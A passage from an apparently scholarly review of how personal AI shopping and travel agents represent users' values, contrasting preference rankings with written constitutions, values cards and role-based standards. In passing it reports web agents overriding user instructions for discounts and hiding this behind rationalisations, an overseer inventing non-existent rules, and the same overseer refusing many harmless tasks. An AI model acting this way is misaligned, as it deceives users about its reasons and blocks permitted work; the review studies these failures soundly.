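5. So the agent acts for a thinner person than its user.

The criticised approach is common in research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about making AI systems act in line with human values. Of these, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, 87% relied on maximising utility, and 79% did not define values. These figures probably overstate how common the approach is, because the reviewers found the papers by following citations from four well-known ones about training models on human preferences. The papers also date from 2016 to 2024 and concern AI models in general. Only 3% gave a "thick" description of values, meaning one that places them in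 people's lives, but the reviewers agreed on that question barely half the time.

### Where the ranking comes from

An agent can do a lot without ranking anything. If the user tells it to reorder dishwasher tablets when the box runs low, it only has to follow the rule. But if the usual brand is out of stock, the agent has to rank two options by deciding whether the user would rather wait or try another brand. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a rational agent doesn't need a complete ranking. The critics' complaint applies even to a short ranking, because it is about what rankings leave out.

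The claim that the ranking comes from purchases and clicks is easier to deny. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a system trained on people's television choices can't recommend a financial product, whereas an agent that works in ordinary language can use anything its user tells it. *Paying to Know* (2026), a paper on markets for product information, reports that almost all shopping agents still lack any model of their user. If so, their fault is different from having a thin model.

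Even so, agents are likely to end up relying on users' behaviour again. Few people want to answer twenty questions before buying a kettle, so agents will fill the gaps from past purchases. Companies also judge their agents by sales. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, cites a claim by Mastercard that its assistant Shopping Muse (unrelated to Meta's Muse) turns shoppers into buyers 15% to 20% more often than ordinary search does. If a developer adjusts an agent to raise that number, purchases again determine what the agent does. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, describe a similar slide in social media, where a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue.

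To turn behaviour into a ranking, a designer also needs a theory of how people choose. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the usual one in AI research is that the chance of a person picking option $c$ rises with its expected utility:

$$P(c)\propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose a user has booked the nonstop flight on the first three of four trips and the connection on the fourth. With $\beta$ set to 1, the inferred utility of the nonstop is about 1.1 higher than the connection's, and the fourth booking counts as a mistake. But perhaps the user had promised to meet someone on the first three trips and had made no such promise on the fourth. The formula could account for these promises if the designer had thought to include them.

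Whether agents maximise depends partly on what the word means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function. In the everyday sense, shopping agents have been rather poor maximisers. GPT-4.1, for example, sometimes failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products.

If agents get better at optimising, the values their rankings leave out will matter more. Suppose an agent scores hotels only on price and comfort, but its user also cares how hotels treat their staff. If the agent picks the first decent hotel it finds, that hotel will probably treat its staff about as well as most do. If it searches 10,000 hotels for the best value, the one it picks may well be cheap partly because it pays low wages.

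### What a ranking leaves out

Most of the dispute is about the claim that a ranking leaves out some of what people value. The classic argument comes from the economist Amartya Sen, whose *Rational Fools* (1977) divided people's motives into three. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists them as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill and you try to stop it, you are acting from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Sympathy fits the idea that people choose whatever makes them better off, but commitment doesn't, because the person may knowingly choose something that leaves them worse off.

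Suppose a user buys fair-trade coffee for $14 when ordinary coffee costs $9. If she does this purely from sympathy in Sen's sense, the extra $5 buys her relief from an unpleasant thought. An agent that looked after only her welfare could provide the same relief for nothing, by ordering the $9 coffee and keeping news about coffee growers away from her. If she buys it from commitment, the agent would betray her by doing this, because she wants the growers to earn more whether or not she ever thinks about them. Both motives lead to the same purchases, so the agent can't infer her motive from how she ranks coffees.

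Sen complained that economists use one preference ranking for too many purposes. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he says they expect it to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up what they think should be done, and describe what they actually do. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he writes, "must be a bit of a fool". A record of purchases is decent evidence of what a user does, but the designer of a personal agent is tempted to treat it also as evidence of the user's interests, welfare and views about what should be done.

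Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a preference is "thin" because it records which option a user favours but not why. Without the reason, an agent will find it hard to predict what the user would think of a new option. Suppose two users buy fair-trade coffee, one because she cares about growers' wages and the other so that colleagues will see the label in the office kitchen. If a small grower pays good wages but can't afford the label, only the first user would want its coffee.

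A ranking of preferences also doesn't show whether the reason behind it is the person's own. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, someone puts career ahead of relationships, and the ranking is the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. An agent that manages this person's calendar will learn to accept late meetings and decline dinners with friends. This serves an ambitious user well, but a user who is afraid of her manager would be better off with an agent that found her a way out of a late meeting.

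Economists could set such choices aside, as Bernheim and Rangel proposed for misunderstandings. Edelman and colleagues reply that economists can't tell from the theory of preferences which choices to discount, so they have to bring in a judgement from outside it. This is true, but it is a minor problem in the clear cases, because hardly anyone disputes that a choice made at gunpoint counts for less. It matters more with the frightened employee, since nearly everyone works under some pressure and the agent would have to decide how much pressure is enough to discount a choice.

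A person's reasons for a preference also determine how far it extends. Krier imagines a health insurer offering a user an immediate discount if the user's agent discourages sugary purchases. Edelman and colleagues mention someone who prioritises health so they can be present for their children. The insurer's deal would serve that parent's preference for health, but it would work against the reason for it if the agent talked them out of buying ice cream with their children.

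A single score also hides gaps like the one between the law firm and the orchestra. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, someone can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

### Whether a richer utility function solves the problem

Defenders of utility functions can reasonably reply that the theory doesn't assume people care only about money or themselves. A utility function can score any outcome, including what coffee growers earn, whether the user kept her word and how much her sister enjoyed dinner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant much of this. They discuss utility functions that give weight to other people's utility, and note that a function defined over a whole sequence of events can represent the wish to keep a promise made weeks ago. On this view, Sen's committed coffee buyer prefers a world in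 which growers earn more, and an agent that knows this will choose coffee accordingly.

But a utility function that can include anything can fit any behaviour. Suppose a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. One function that fits scores apples higher than oranges. Another gives a score of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Both explain the purchases perfectly, but the second is useless for deciding what to buy next week. Sen's challenge fails against a theory this flexible only because no behaviour could count against it.

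To be useful, the function has to have restricted contents. If it includes only fares and arrival times, it makes definite predictions, and they are wrong about anyone who would keep a costly promise. So the designer adds promises, perhaps like this:

$$U=-\text{cost in dollars}+60\times\text{promises kept}$$

An agent that gets 60 points for each promise kept, with each point worth a dollar, handles the sister at the airport fairly well, since it will spend up to $60 extra to meet her on time. But it will also make easy promises in the user's name to collect the points. The designer can fix that by subtracting 60 points for each broken promise instead, though the agent will then break a promise to save $61. It also needs a rule for when the sister has released the user from the promise.

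A competent designer can add all these corrections, but each one comes from the designer's understanding of promises and could not have been learned from any amount of data on which flights the user booked.

So the reply justifies using a utility function to write down what someone cares about, but not treating the user as an optimising consumer, which was attractive because the agent could fill in the function by watching what people buy. Part of Sen's complaint also holds. A function that includes the growers' wages may describe the user's choices correctly, but it no longer measures how well off she is, so an agent that maximises it can't assume it is making her better off.

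The understanding could also come from the agent. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about promises, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that they may roughly understand many such ideas, although in 2024 they doubted that the models could reason with them reliably. This weakens the criticism considerably for agents that work from plain language. An agent given the sentence "I told my sister I'd meet her at five" has the user's reason, and loses it only if a later part of the system reduces it to a score.

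### A price on diesel fumes

Krier's proposal for bargaining between agents deliberately reduces reasons to a number. In his example, the user has a child with asthma, so the user's agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and chooses the cheaper option. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the quickest way to the hospital, the residents' agents drop the price to zero or even pay her to come through.

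A ban on diesel treats a mild dislike of fumes the same as asthma, and a frivolous trip the same as an urgent one. But the fee can depend on how much the fumes matter to the family that day, and the family gets some money if the truck does come. The driver doesn't have to learn that a child is sick.

Prices also keep agents from flooding a market with requests. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers look for contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests and answered 2% of them instead of 48%, and the overall benefit fell by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. The simulation defined each customer only by six weights on what contractors offer, so these were optimising consumers by design. Still, anyone who wants to do without prices needs another way to limit the messages a million agents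 send one another.

But the fee doesn't show why the parents set it. A neighbour with healthy lungs who finds trucks ugly may set the same fee, and the truck's agent will treat both households the same way. The fee also doesn't account for where the truck goes instead, which may be past another child whose parents have a cheaper agent. If the truck's agent pays the fee, the parents receive the money, but their child still breathes the fumes.

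Wealth affects the fee too. Let $h$ be the harm that one truck does to a family, and $\lambda$ the value of an extra dollar to that family. The lowest fee the family would accept is

$$p=\frac{h}{\lambda}$$

Suppose two families have children who are equally ill, so that $h$ is 10 for both. An extra dollar is worth 2 to the richer family and 5 to the poorer one, which needs it more. The richer family therefore asks for $5 and the poorer one for $2. If a detour costs $3, the truck avoids the richer family's street and drives down the poorer family's.

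Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights for little because he needs the cash, and that who holds the rights to begin with is a constitutional choice. He also expects residents' agents to bargain as a bloc. But if everyone on the poorer street has similar finances, this changes only the price. The bloc could push the fee from $2 to almost $3, and the truck would still come because each family would rather have the money. Subsidised agents would have the same limitation. Krier also suggests giving everyone some "agent wealth" to spend as they like, which would help more because an extra dollar would then matter less to the poorer family.

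For matters such as a neighbourhood's character, he also proposes a second kind of negotiation in which everyone has an equal vote, which would remove the effect of wealth. However, he gives delivery routes as an example of what people should settle by payment, and it isn't clear who decides which matters are settled by payment and which by vote. Equal votes would also be a flawed way to settle delivery routes, because forty households that want their parcels by noon would outvote the one whose child can't breathe.

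The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) helps explain why the fee seems wrong to many people even when the calculation supports it. Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, using commodities but loving their children and respecting their colleagues. Markets suit things that people rightly value just for their use. A market responds to what people want and can pay for, whether the want is an urgent need or a whim, and people who dislike what it offers can go elsewhere but have no forum to argue in. A parent asked for the lowest acceptable fee might refuse to name one. An economist could record the refusal as an extremely high price, but the parent may mean that the child's breathing isn't for sale.

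Putting a price on an obligation can also change how people see it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late pickups rose and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy. A driver who has paid the clean air fee may likewise feel entitled to leave the engine running.

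An obvious objection to Anderson is that parents often trade their children's health for other things. They rent a flat on a busy road because it is cheaper or because a shorter commute gives them more evenings at home. She could answer that these parents are weighing two things they want for the child, which is different from selling one of them to a delivery company. But a family that takes the $2 because it is behind on rent is also acting for the child, and an agent that refused the money on principle would not serve that family well.

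### When choosing is part of the value

An agent could pick exactly what its user would have picked and still take something away, if the user wanted to do the choosing. Shahidi and colleagues assume that people want agents only for the results, since nobody enjoys watching software compile prices for gas grills. That is surely true of gas grills, but people may want to make some other choices themselves.

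A well-chosen object may not be enough when the user is buying a present. Bartholomew, whose article draws on work with Samuel Becher, another law professor, argues that choosing a gift involves imagining what the other person would like and taking trouble over it, and that this effort matters as much as the object. An agent might find a scarf that the user's mother likes better than anything the user would have found, but she may like it less if she learns that an agent chose it. Bartholomew also describes buying fair-trade coffee as a way of exercising one's own moral judgement. By that standard, even an agent that knows the user's commitment and acts on it perfectly has taken over something the user wanted to do herself.

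Bartholomew cites a study of people booking travel in which participants deliberately chose trips that didn't match their stated preferences once they learned that their choices could be predicted. Better predictions would not have helped an agent, because participants objected to being predictable. The effect may be smaller when a bad choice has real consequences, such as a week in the wrong hotel.

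A utility function can also account for this by adding a bonus for anything the user picks personally. The agent's best option is then to leave the choice to the user, which seems correct. But the agent still has to know which choices the user wants to make personally, and Wheeler and colleagues found that people differ in how much of an activity they would hand over.

Some of the losses Bartholomew lists seem doubtful. One is anticipation, the pleasure of looking forward to something after choosing it, but many people look forward to a holiday that somebody else booked. Much shopping is also just a chore. A parent who stops comparing washing powder prices and spends the time cooking with the children loses very little.

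The more serious worry is about long-term effects. Bartholomew and Becher (2026), in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, argue that shopping cultivates habits of evaluation and judgement that people use throughout their lives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent could pursue a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing their capacity to revise it. Someone whose agent has bought clothes in the same style for five years may never see anything that would change their mind. This is still speculation, since personal agents haven't been around long enough for anyone to measure the effect. Such narrowing may also do little harm, since people who have always dressed the same way seem to manage.

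### Values that people can only pursue together

One person can't create a friendly street or a decent school system alone. Edelman and colleagues give the example of education, where political pressure focuses schools on test scores, and parents and voters then choose among options that differ mainly in their scores. Many of them may want schools to produce creative and well-rounded citizens, but none of the options represents that goal, so their choices don't reveal it. If every family had an agent that found the best-scoring school within five miles, the scores would matter even more.

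But Krier's agents would be well suited to some shared problems. Suppose 20 families live near a school, and driving there saves each family time worth $5. Each car's fumes do 40 cents' worth of harm to each of the 20 families, or $8 in total. A family deciding alone compares the $5 it gains with the 40 cents of harm its car does to it, and drives. When everyone drives, each family gains $5 but suffers $8 of harm, so it ends up $3 worse off than if they had all walked. Agents could agree in seconds that everyone will walk, a deal the families have probably wanted for years but never organised.

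This works because each family already knew what it wanted and could have said how much it was worth to them. People also settle shared questions by asking what would happen if everybody did the same, or what someone in their position ought to do. Edelman and colleagues argue that a model of people as separate optimisers can't represent this reasoning properly. The lower rate of even splits when agents bargained over a used car may be a small example. Communities also change their minds by arguing, and a system that collects only rankings can count the people on each side but can't record what they said to each other.

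Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, supposes for the sake of argument that everyone has an agent perfectly aligned with them. Companies and governments will have agents too, and can spend far more on them. At present, humans do a company's thinking, so one person can sometimes outwit a large company. That becomes much less likely when a person's cheap agent faces one with a hundred times the computing power. A company's agents can also share information and follow one plan, while the agents of a thousand citizens serve people who want different things. Kulveit therefore expects individuals to lose influence even as their tools improve.

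Krier presents this as a bet, and says that nobody has a good theory of how agents of unequal ability bargain. Anthropic's small trial gives him some support, since people with the weaker model got worse prices. On coordination, he answers that 10,000 residents' agents could form a bloc "in a nanosecond" when a factory wants to increase its emissions. That would remove the effort of organising, which often defeats residents now. But if half of them want compensation and the other half want the factory gone, forming a bloc quickly doesn't settle what it should ask for.

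Kulveit thinks people will need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. He still wants individuals to have agents, since otherwise only companies and governments would have them.

### Whether a human representative would do better

People who act for others also simplify them. An estate agent knows roughly what price the seller hopes for and how soon they need to move. Human proxies often get patients' wishes wrong, as Sim and colleagues noted, and a city council that bans diesel knows much less about the child with asthma than Krier's agent does. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a response to Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild criticises researchers for comparing AI agents with nearly omniscient ideals instead of the humans they would assist or replace. He adds that when an agent fails to infer what someone wants, it is often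 because the person's own idea of it is vague or changing.

Critics need to show more than that an agent acts on a simplified picture of its user, because a brother or a lawyer does too. The more important questions are what the agent leaves out and whether it notices. A brother may have no idea what his sister would pay to avoid changing planes, but he knows what a promise is and would probably call her before breaking one of hers. A mistake in a popular model also affects millions of people in the same way, whereas his mistakes affect only her.

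The optimising consumer is a good model for many purchases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that with groceries or travel planning, people usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort, and a single ranking can represent those trade-offs. Anderson's argument also allows for this, since most groceries are clearly commodities. People mostly use Muse for shopping, so the criticism may have little bearing on much of what personal agents do today.

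Product categories don't identify the exceptions. Coffee is a grocery and the flight to Chicago was travel planning, but the coffee involved a commitment, and the flight involved a promise and possibly the Sabbath. An agent could treat its user as a consumer by default and switch when something else is at stake, but it would have to recognise those cases. A list of past orders doesn't show whether someone bought a bag of coffee on principle or for the taste.

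## Designs that represent reasons, roles and commitments

An agent could tell whether the coffee buyer was acting on principle or taste if it knew her reason as well as her orders. The easiest way to provide reasons is to let users describe what they care about in plain language. Some researchers want to go further, either by setting a fixed format for these descriptions or by giving the agent duties that apply no matter who its user is.

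### Values as written text

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype overseer, named after Freud's term for the conscience, that checks an agent's plan before the agent acts. For example, it can check a purchase after one program has found the item and before another pays for it. The user picks one or more "Creed Constitutions", which are written sets of rules for groups such as vegans or people who keep Jewish dietary law, and sets how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate).

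The superego first checks the plan against a "universal ethical floor" that no user can switch off, and blocks the plan if it violates that floor. It then checks the plan against the user's own constitutions. It blocks a plan that breaks a rule set at 5, asks the user what to do when rules conflict or are unclear, and otherwise suggests an alternative that complies. Someone who refuses pork for religious reasons but only dislikes aubergine can therefore record the two differently.

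The prototype made agents much safer. On a benchmark of harmful tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 53% on its own and 99% with the superego. At first, adding the superego also raised refusals of harmless tasks from 5% to about 75%, though Watson and colleagues thought many of these tasks looked suspicious. But the benchmarks tested only the universal floor, not whether, for example, a vegan's agent bought vegan food. Trials with users were still to come.

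When the researchers loaded 28 constitutions at once to plan a picnic, the model used only a few and justified its plan by citing others that did not exist, including a "Trauma-Aware" constitution. Newer models may handle long instructions better, but inventing a rule is a bad failure in a system that is supposed to follow the user's rules.

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that written values change what an agent does. The researchers gave four web agents 14 tasks on copies of real shopping, travel, dining and housing sites. The instructions included a broad value such as universalism, a specific preference such as choosing vegan options, or neither. Both values and preferences affected how the agents searched and the outcome. Without either, the agents took the shortest route and leaned towards frugality.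 But discounts and advertisements often overrode the instructions, and the agents then produced rationalisations that hid this.

Edelman and colleagues call this general approach "values-as-text" and argue that text alone doesn't settle what a principle means in a new case. In their example, an AI system is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction is consistent with providing the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving answers. Developers can add a clarification after something goes wrong, but they can't easily predict its effects. Adding "be safe", for example, might make the system refuse every medical question.

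Watson and colleagues' experience partly supports this. Their superego initially refused 52% of harmless tasks when it supervised Claude Sonnet 4. They had to tell it, among other things, that people with access to an email account are normally allowed to use it, which a human assistant would have assumed. However, two rounds of rewording cut these refusals to 2%, the same as without the superego, while refusals of harmful tasks fell only from 100% to 97%. So patching can work well when a benchmark reveals the gaps, but a user has no benchmark and would discover a gap when the agent made a mistake, such as a bad booking.

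Conflicts between constitutions are harder to patch. Watson and colleagues are considering a scheme that would give each constitution a weight $w_i$, score how severely a plan violates it as $s_i$, and choose the plan with the lowest total:

$$\text{violation cost}=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

This would let an agent accept a minor breach of one rule to avoid a serious breach of another. It also puts the rules back on a single scale, so the designer again has to decide how many small breaches equal a large one.

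### What a person pays attention to

Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", structured representations that record reasons and social meaning as well as rankings. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. For example, a model might count something as a value only if the person sees it as part of living well, not just as a means to something else.

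Edelman and colleagues' main proposal for personal agents is the "value-stewardship agent", which would help its user work out what they care about and then act on it. If the user wanted to live more healthily, the agent might ask what health meant to them. If they cared about having energy and enjoying exercise rather than getting better blood tests, it would suggest a dance class before a stricter diet. The user could inspect and dispute the agent's record of their values. The agent would also avoid plans that met an immediate goal but gradually undermined other things the user valued. Edelman and colleagues describe what such an agent should be able to do but have not built one, and they call thick models "still mostly theoretical".

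The best-developed format comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria that people use when they choose. For example, if you want to reconnect with an old friend over dinner, you might look for a restaurant that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues count only the second criterion as part of a value, because intimacy is part of what you care about in a friendship, while being open is only a practical requirement.

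They call such criteria "attentional policies" because each describes something a person pays attention to when a choice matters to them. A "values card" lists a few that belong together, with a title and a short summary. The format distinguishes people who would use the same word for their values. Among three people who value honesty, one might look for weaknesses in the evidence for their own claims, another for ways a listener could misunderstand them, and the third for a feeling that they mean what they are saying. An agent drafting emails for all three would need to know more than that they value honesty.

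To act on a card, the agent checks which option offers more of what the card lists. For the family dinner in Chicago, an interviewer might ask the user what they look forward to at family dinners. If the user answered "chances to cook with my mother before everyone arrives", the agent would look for a flight that lands well before dinner.

### From one person's card to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues designed these cards for a process called Moral Graph Elicitation, which combines many people's values into guidance for an AI model. It works as follows:

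1. A participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. One of the three in the trial came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a slogan, it might ask what good the slogan protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
3. GPT-4 writes a values card, and the participant edits it until they are satisfied.
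4. The model finds pairs of cards where one might improve on the other, and writes stories about people who move from the first value to the second. Participants say whether the person in each story became wiser.
5. If most of them agree, the two cards are joined by an arrow in the "moral graph", labelled with the situation it applies to.
6. PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, finds the values that the arrows favour most. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D.

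Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. Each participant then saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. 89% thought their own value's position was fair, even though the process included abortion.

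It doesn't show that an agent can serve one person, however. Someone may think the group's verdict on how a public chatbot should advise strangers is fair, but not want their own agent to follow the winning value when it manages their calendar. Klingefjord and colleagues also had not trained a model on the graph, so participants were judging a diagram, not an AI system's behaviour. They mention personalised models only as a fallback for conflicts that the graph can't resolve.

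The interview is more relevant to personal agents, because it produces one person's card before anyone votes. But the trial provides little evidence of how well a card would guide purchases. In one test, participants saw cards written for their question mixed with cards written for other questions, and chose which values would be wise to apply to their own. They chose the two kinds at almost the same rate (38.2% and 38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that cards apply to new situations. But the cards may also have been general enough to suit almost any sensitive conversation, in which case they might not help an agent choose between two flights.

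### Standards for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agent should follow standards suited to its role instead of treating its user's preferences as the final target. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty and doesn't assume that a preference from one part of life applies to another. It helps the user understand the options in a hard choice but leaves the decision to them, and it puts the user's values ahead of a passing request. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone and would refuse to do the harm itself.

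Such an agent stores standards that are the same for every user and a separate estimate of what this user wants. The standards would come from public agreement about how assistants should behave, and developers would train the agent on people's judgements of whether it had met them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate a chatbot's answers for training mostly judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy them. This suggests that developers can teach standards for answering questions, though it is weaker evidence about agents that spend money.

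The idea is familiar from law. In the United States, a client decides the goals of a case, including whether to settle, while the lawyer handles much of the strategy. The lawyer must keep the client informed, protect their secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and not lie to the other side. These duties apply before the lawyer knows anything about the client's personality. An agent with similar duties could refuse to invent a medical emergency for the airline without first estimating how its user felt about lying. This is a considerable advantage, because models have much more information about people in general than about any one user.

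A guardian acts for someone who can't make their own decisions. Many American states require guardians to decide as the person would have, if they can find that out, and otherwise to act in the person's best interests. This rule would suit an agent speaking for an unconscious patient, like the agents Sim and colleagues tested. For a healthy adult booking a flight, a lawyer is a better model, because the client can still answer questions and overrule the lawyer's advice.

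But personal agents, unlike lawyers, have no licence to lose if they break the rules, and no centuries of professional debate about what the rules require. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in AI systems to negotiate the standards for them. For shopping agents, that presumably includes shops, which might disagree with shoppers about how hard a good assistant should bargain. Even with excellent standards, an agent would still have to find out which flight its user wants, just as a scrupulous lawyer has to find out what the client wants.

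### One trip, four designs

Suppose the user asks for the cheapest Friday flight to Chicago and has already allowed the agent to spend up to $250. Dinner is at seven, and the agent knows that the user promised to meet their sister at the airport at five. As before, the $140 flight with a layover lands at eleven, the $190 connection at half past five and the $240 nonstop at four.

| Design | What the agent has stored | What it does |
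|---|---|---|
| Ranking learned from purchases | The user nearly always takes the lowest fare | Books the layover |
| Written constitution | "Put family before money", set at 4 | Books the connection or the nonstop |
| Values card | "Chances to cook with my mother before everyone arrives" | Books the nonstop |
| Role standards | Report conflicts, and leave hard choices to the user | Asks before booking |

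The constitution rules out the layover but doesn't determine which of the remaining flights to book. A model that took "family" to mean only the dinner could book the connection, the cheapest flight that should arrive in time, and leave the sister waiting. A model that also considered the sister would book the nonstop.

The nonstop fits the card better because it leaves time to cook. It also gets the user to the airport in time to meet the sister, but only by luck, since the card doesn't include her. If the user had promised to meet her at three, an agent using only the card would still book the nonstop and wouldn't notice the conflict. So a card can't replace a separate record of promises.

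An agent following role standards would explain that the cheapest flight arrives too late for the dinner and that only the nonstop, which costs $100 more, would let the user keep the promise. This interrupts the user, but it also works for someone who is dreading the dinner and would rather take the layover. The agent could then suggest telling the sister that the user won't be there.

Suppose the family moves the dinner to a restaurant. If an agent with the card learns of the change, it could work out that there is no longer any cooking to arrive early for.

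A designer could combine these approaches by using role standards to decide when to ask, cards to work out what to suggest, and written rules for limits such as the Sabbath. An ordinary ranking could then handle the remaining choices, which would be nearly all the choices on most trips.

### Who decides what counts as a value

Any format for values excludes something. Edelman and colleagues say an interviewer should leave out goals such as "acquiring wealth", because they are only means to other ends. But for someone who grew up in debt, saving $50 may matter a great deal in itself. A good interviewer might ask what the saving is for and record "never having to ask anyone for money" on a card. The user would recognise the card, but only after accepting that thrift didn't count by itself.

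Edelman and colleagues reply that they restrict the form of values, not their content, and that methods based on preferences make similar decisions less openly. A designer could ask a user to compare endless pairs of options, and choosing which pairs to ask about already requires some idea of what matters. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks preferences are neutral, but it doesn't show that the interviewer is right about thrift, or that the format would suit people outside the United States, where Klingefjord and colleagues have not tried it. Klingefjord and colleagues do say whose values they collected, whereas 91% of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed did not identify any particular group.

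### Whether reflection becomes steering

In the abortion interviews, people who began with replies like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up with considerations such as opportunities to consult trusted mentors. The interview may have uncovered what they cared about. But they may have cared about obeying scripture, in which case the model led them to something else that sounded more reasonable by its standards.

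Klingefjord and colleagues can point out that participants edited and approved their own cards, and that those whose first messages sounded most ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. But feeling represented is weak evidence, as Fell's energy study showed when people overtrusted their agents. *AI and My Values* (2026) used a more careful check, in which people compared their own answers to 57 questionnaire items with the answers an AI gave for them after it read their chats. Interviewers also asked whether a mismatch reflected a blind spot in the person or a mistake by the AI. A user can't easily settle that alone, and an articulate agent can usually argue that the user has a blind spot.

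The votes about wisdom have a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like progress, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing half the participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change. If people called that change wiser too, the votes would mostly measure how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

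Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant lets its user's values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating the user. How to distinguish such change from manipulation in practice is one of the open questions that Edelman and colleagues list. It matters especially for a value-stewardship agent, which would ask the user about their values, record the answers and then spend the user's money based on them.

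### Checking the reasons

A user can easily check that a flight lands at four, but not that the agent chose it so the user could cook with their mother. An agent can make the right choice for the wrong reason. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied 121 people using eight everyday dilemmas, each with two possible decisions and two competing values. The researchers generated a reply for every combination of decision and value, so an adviser could recommend the decision a participant's values favoured while appealing to the opposite value.

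Users also have fewer chances to check an agent's work. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of the personal agent OpenClaw, gives the example of an agent that fixes a software bug and submits the fix under the user's name, with few checkpoints along the way.

Proponents reply that a written card makes an agent easier to audit, because anyone can compare the decision with the list. That comparison shows whether the booking fits the card, but not whether the card influenced it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' agents could be swayed by a discount and still give a respectable explanation. A better test is to change only the card. If the agent still chooses a flight that lands at four after the line about cooking is removed, it had some other reason. Priyanshu and colleagues used the same method when they changed only a user's wealth, and it doesn't rely on what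 the agent says about itself.

### When the user only wants a cheap ticket

Many people who ask for the cheapest flight want just that, and would hate having to discuss what family means to them first. Proponents mostly accept this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make an exception for travel planning.

A fifteen-minute interview makes little sense for one ticket, but it might be worthwhile for someone who flies home six times a year, since the agent could reuse the card until the user changed it. The agent would consult the card only if it found something at stake besides the fare, such as a dinner in the calendar or a promise in a message. If the calendar is empty and the user has made no promises, the agent should buy the $140 ticket without asking questions.
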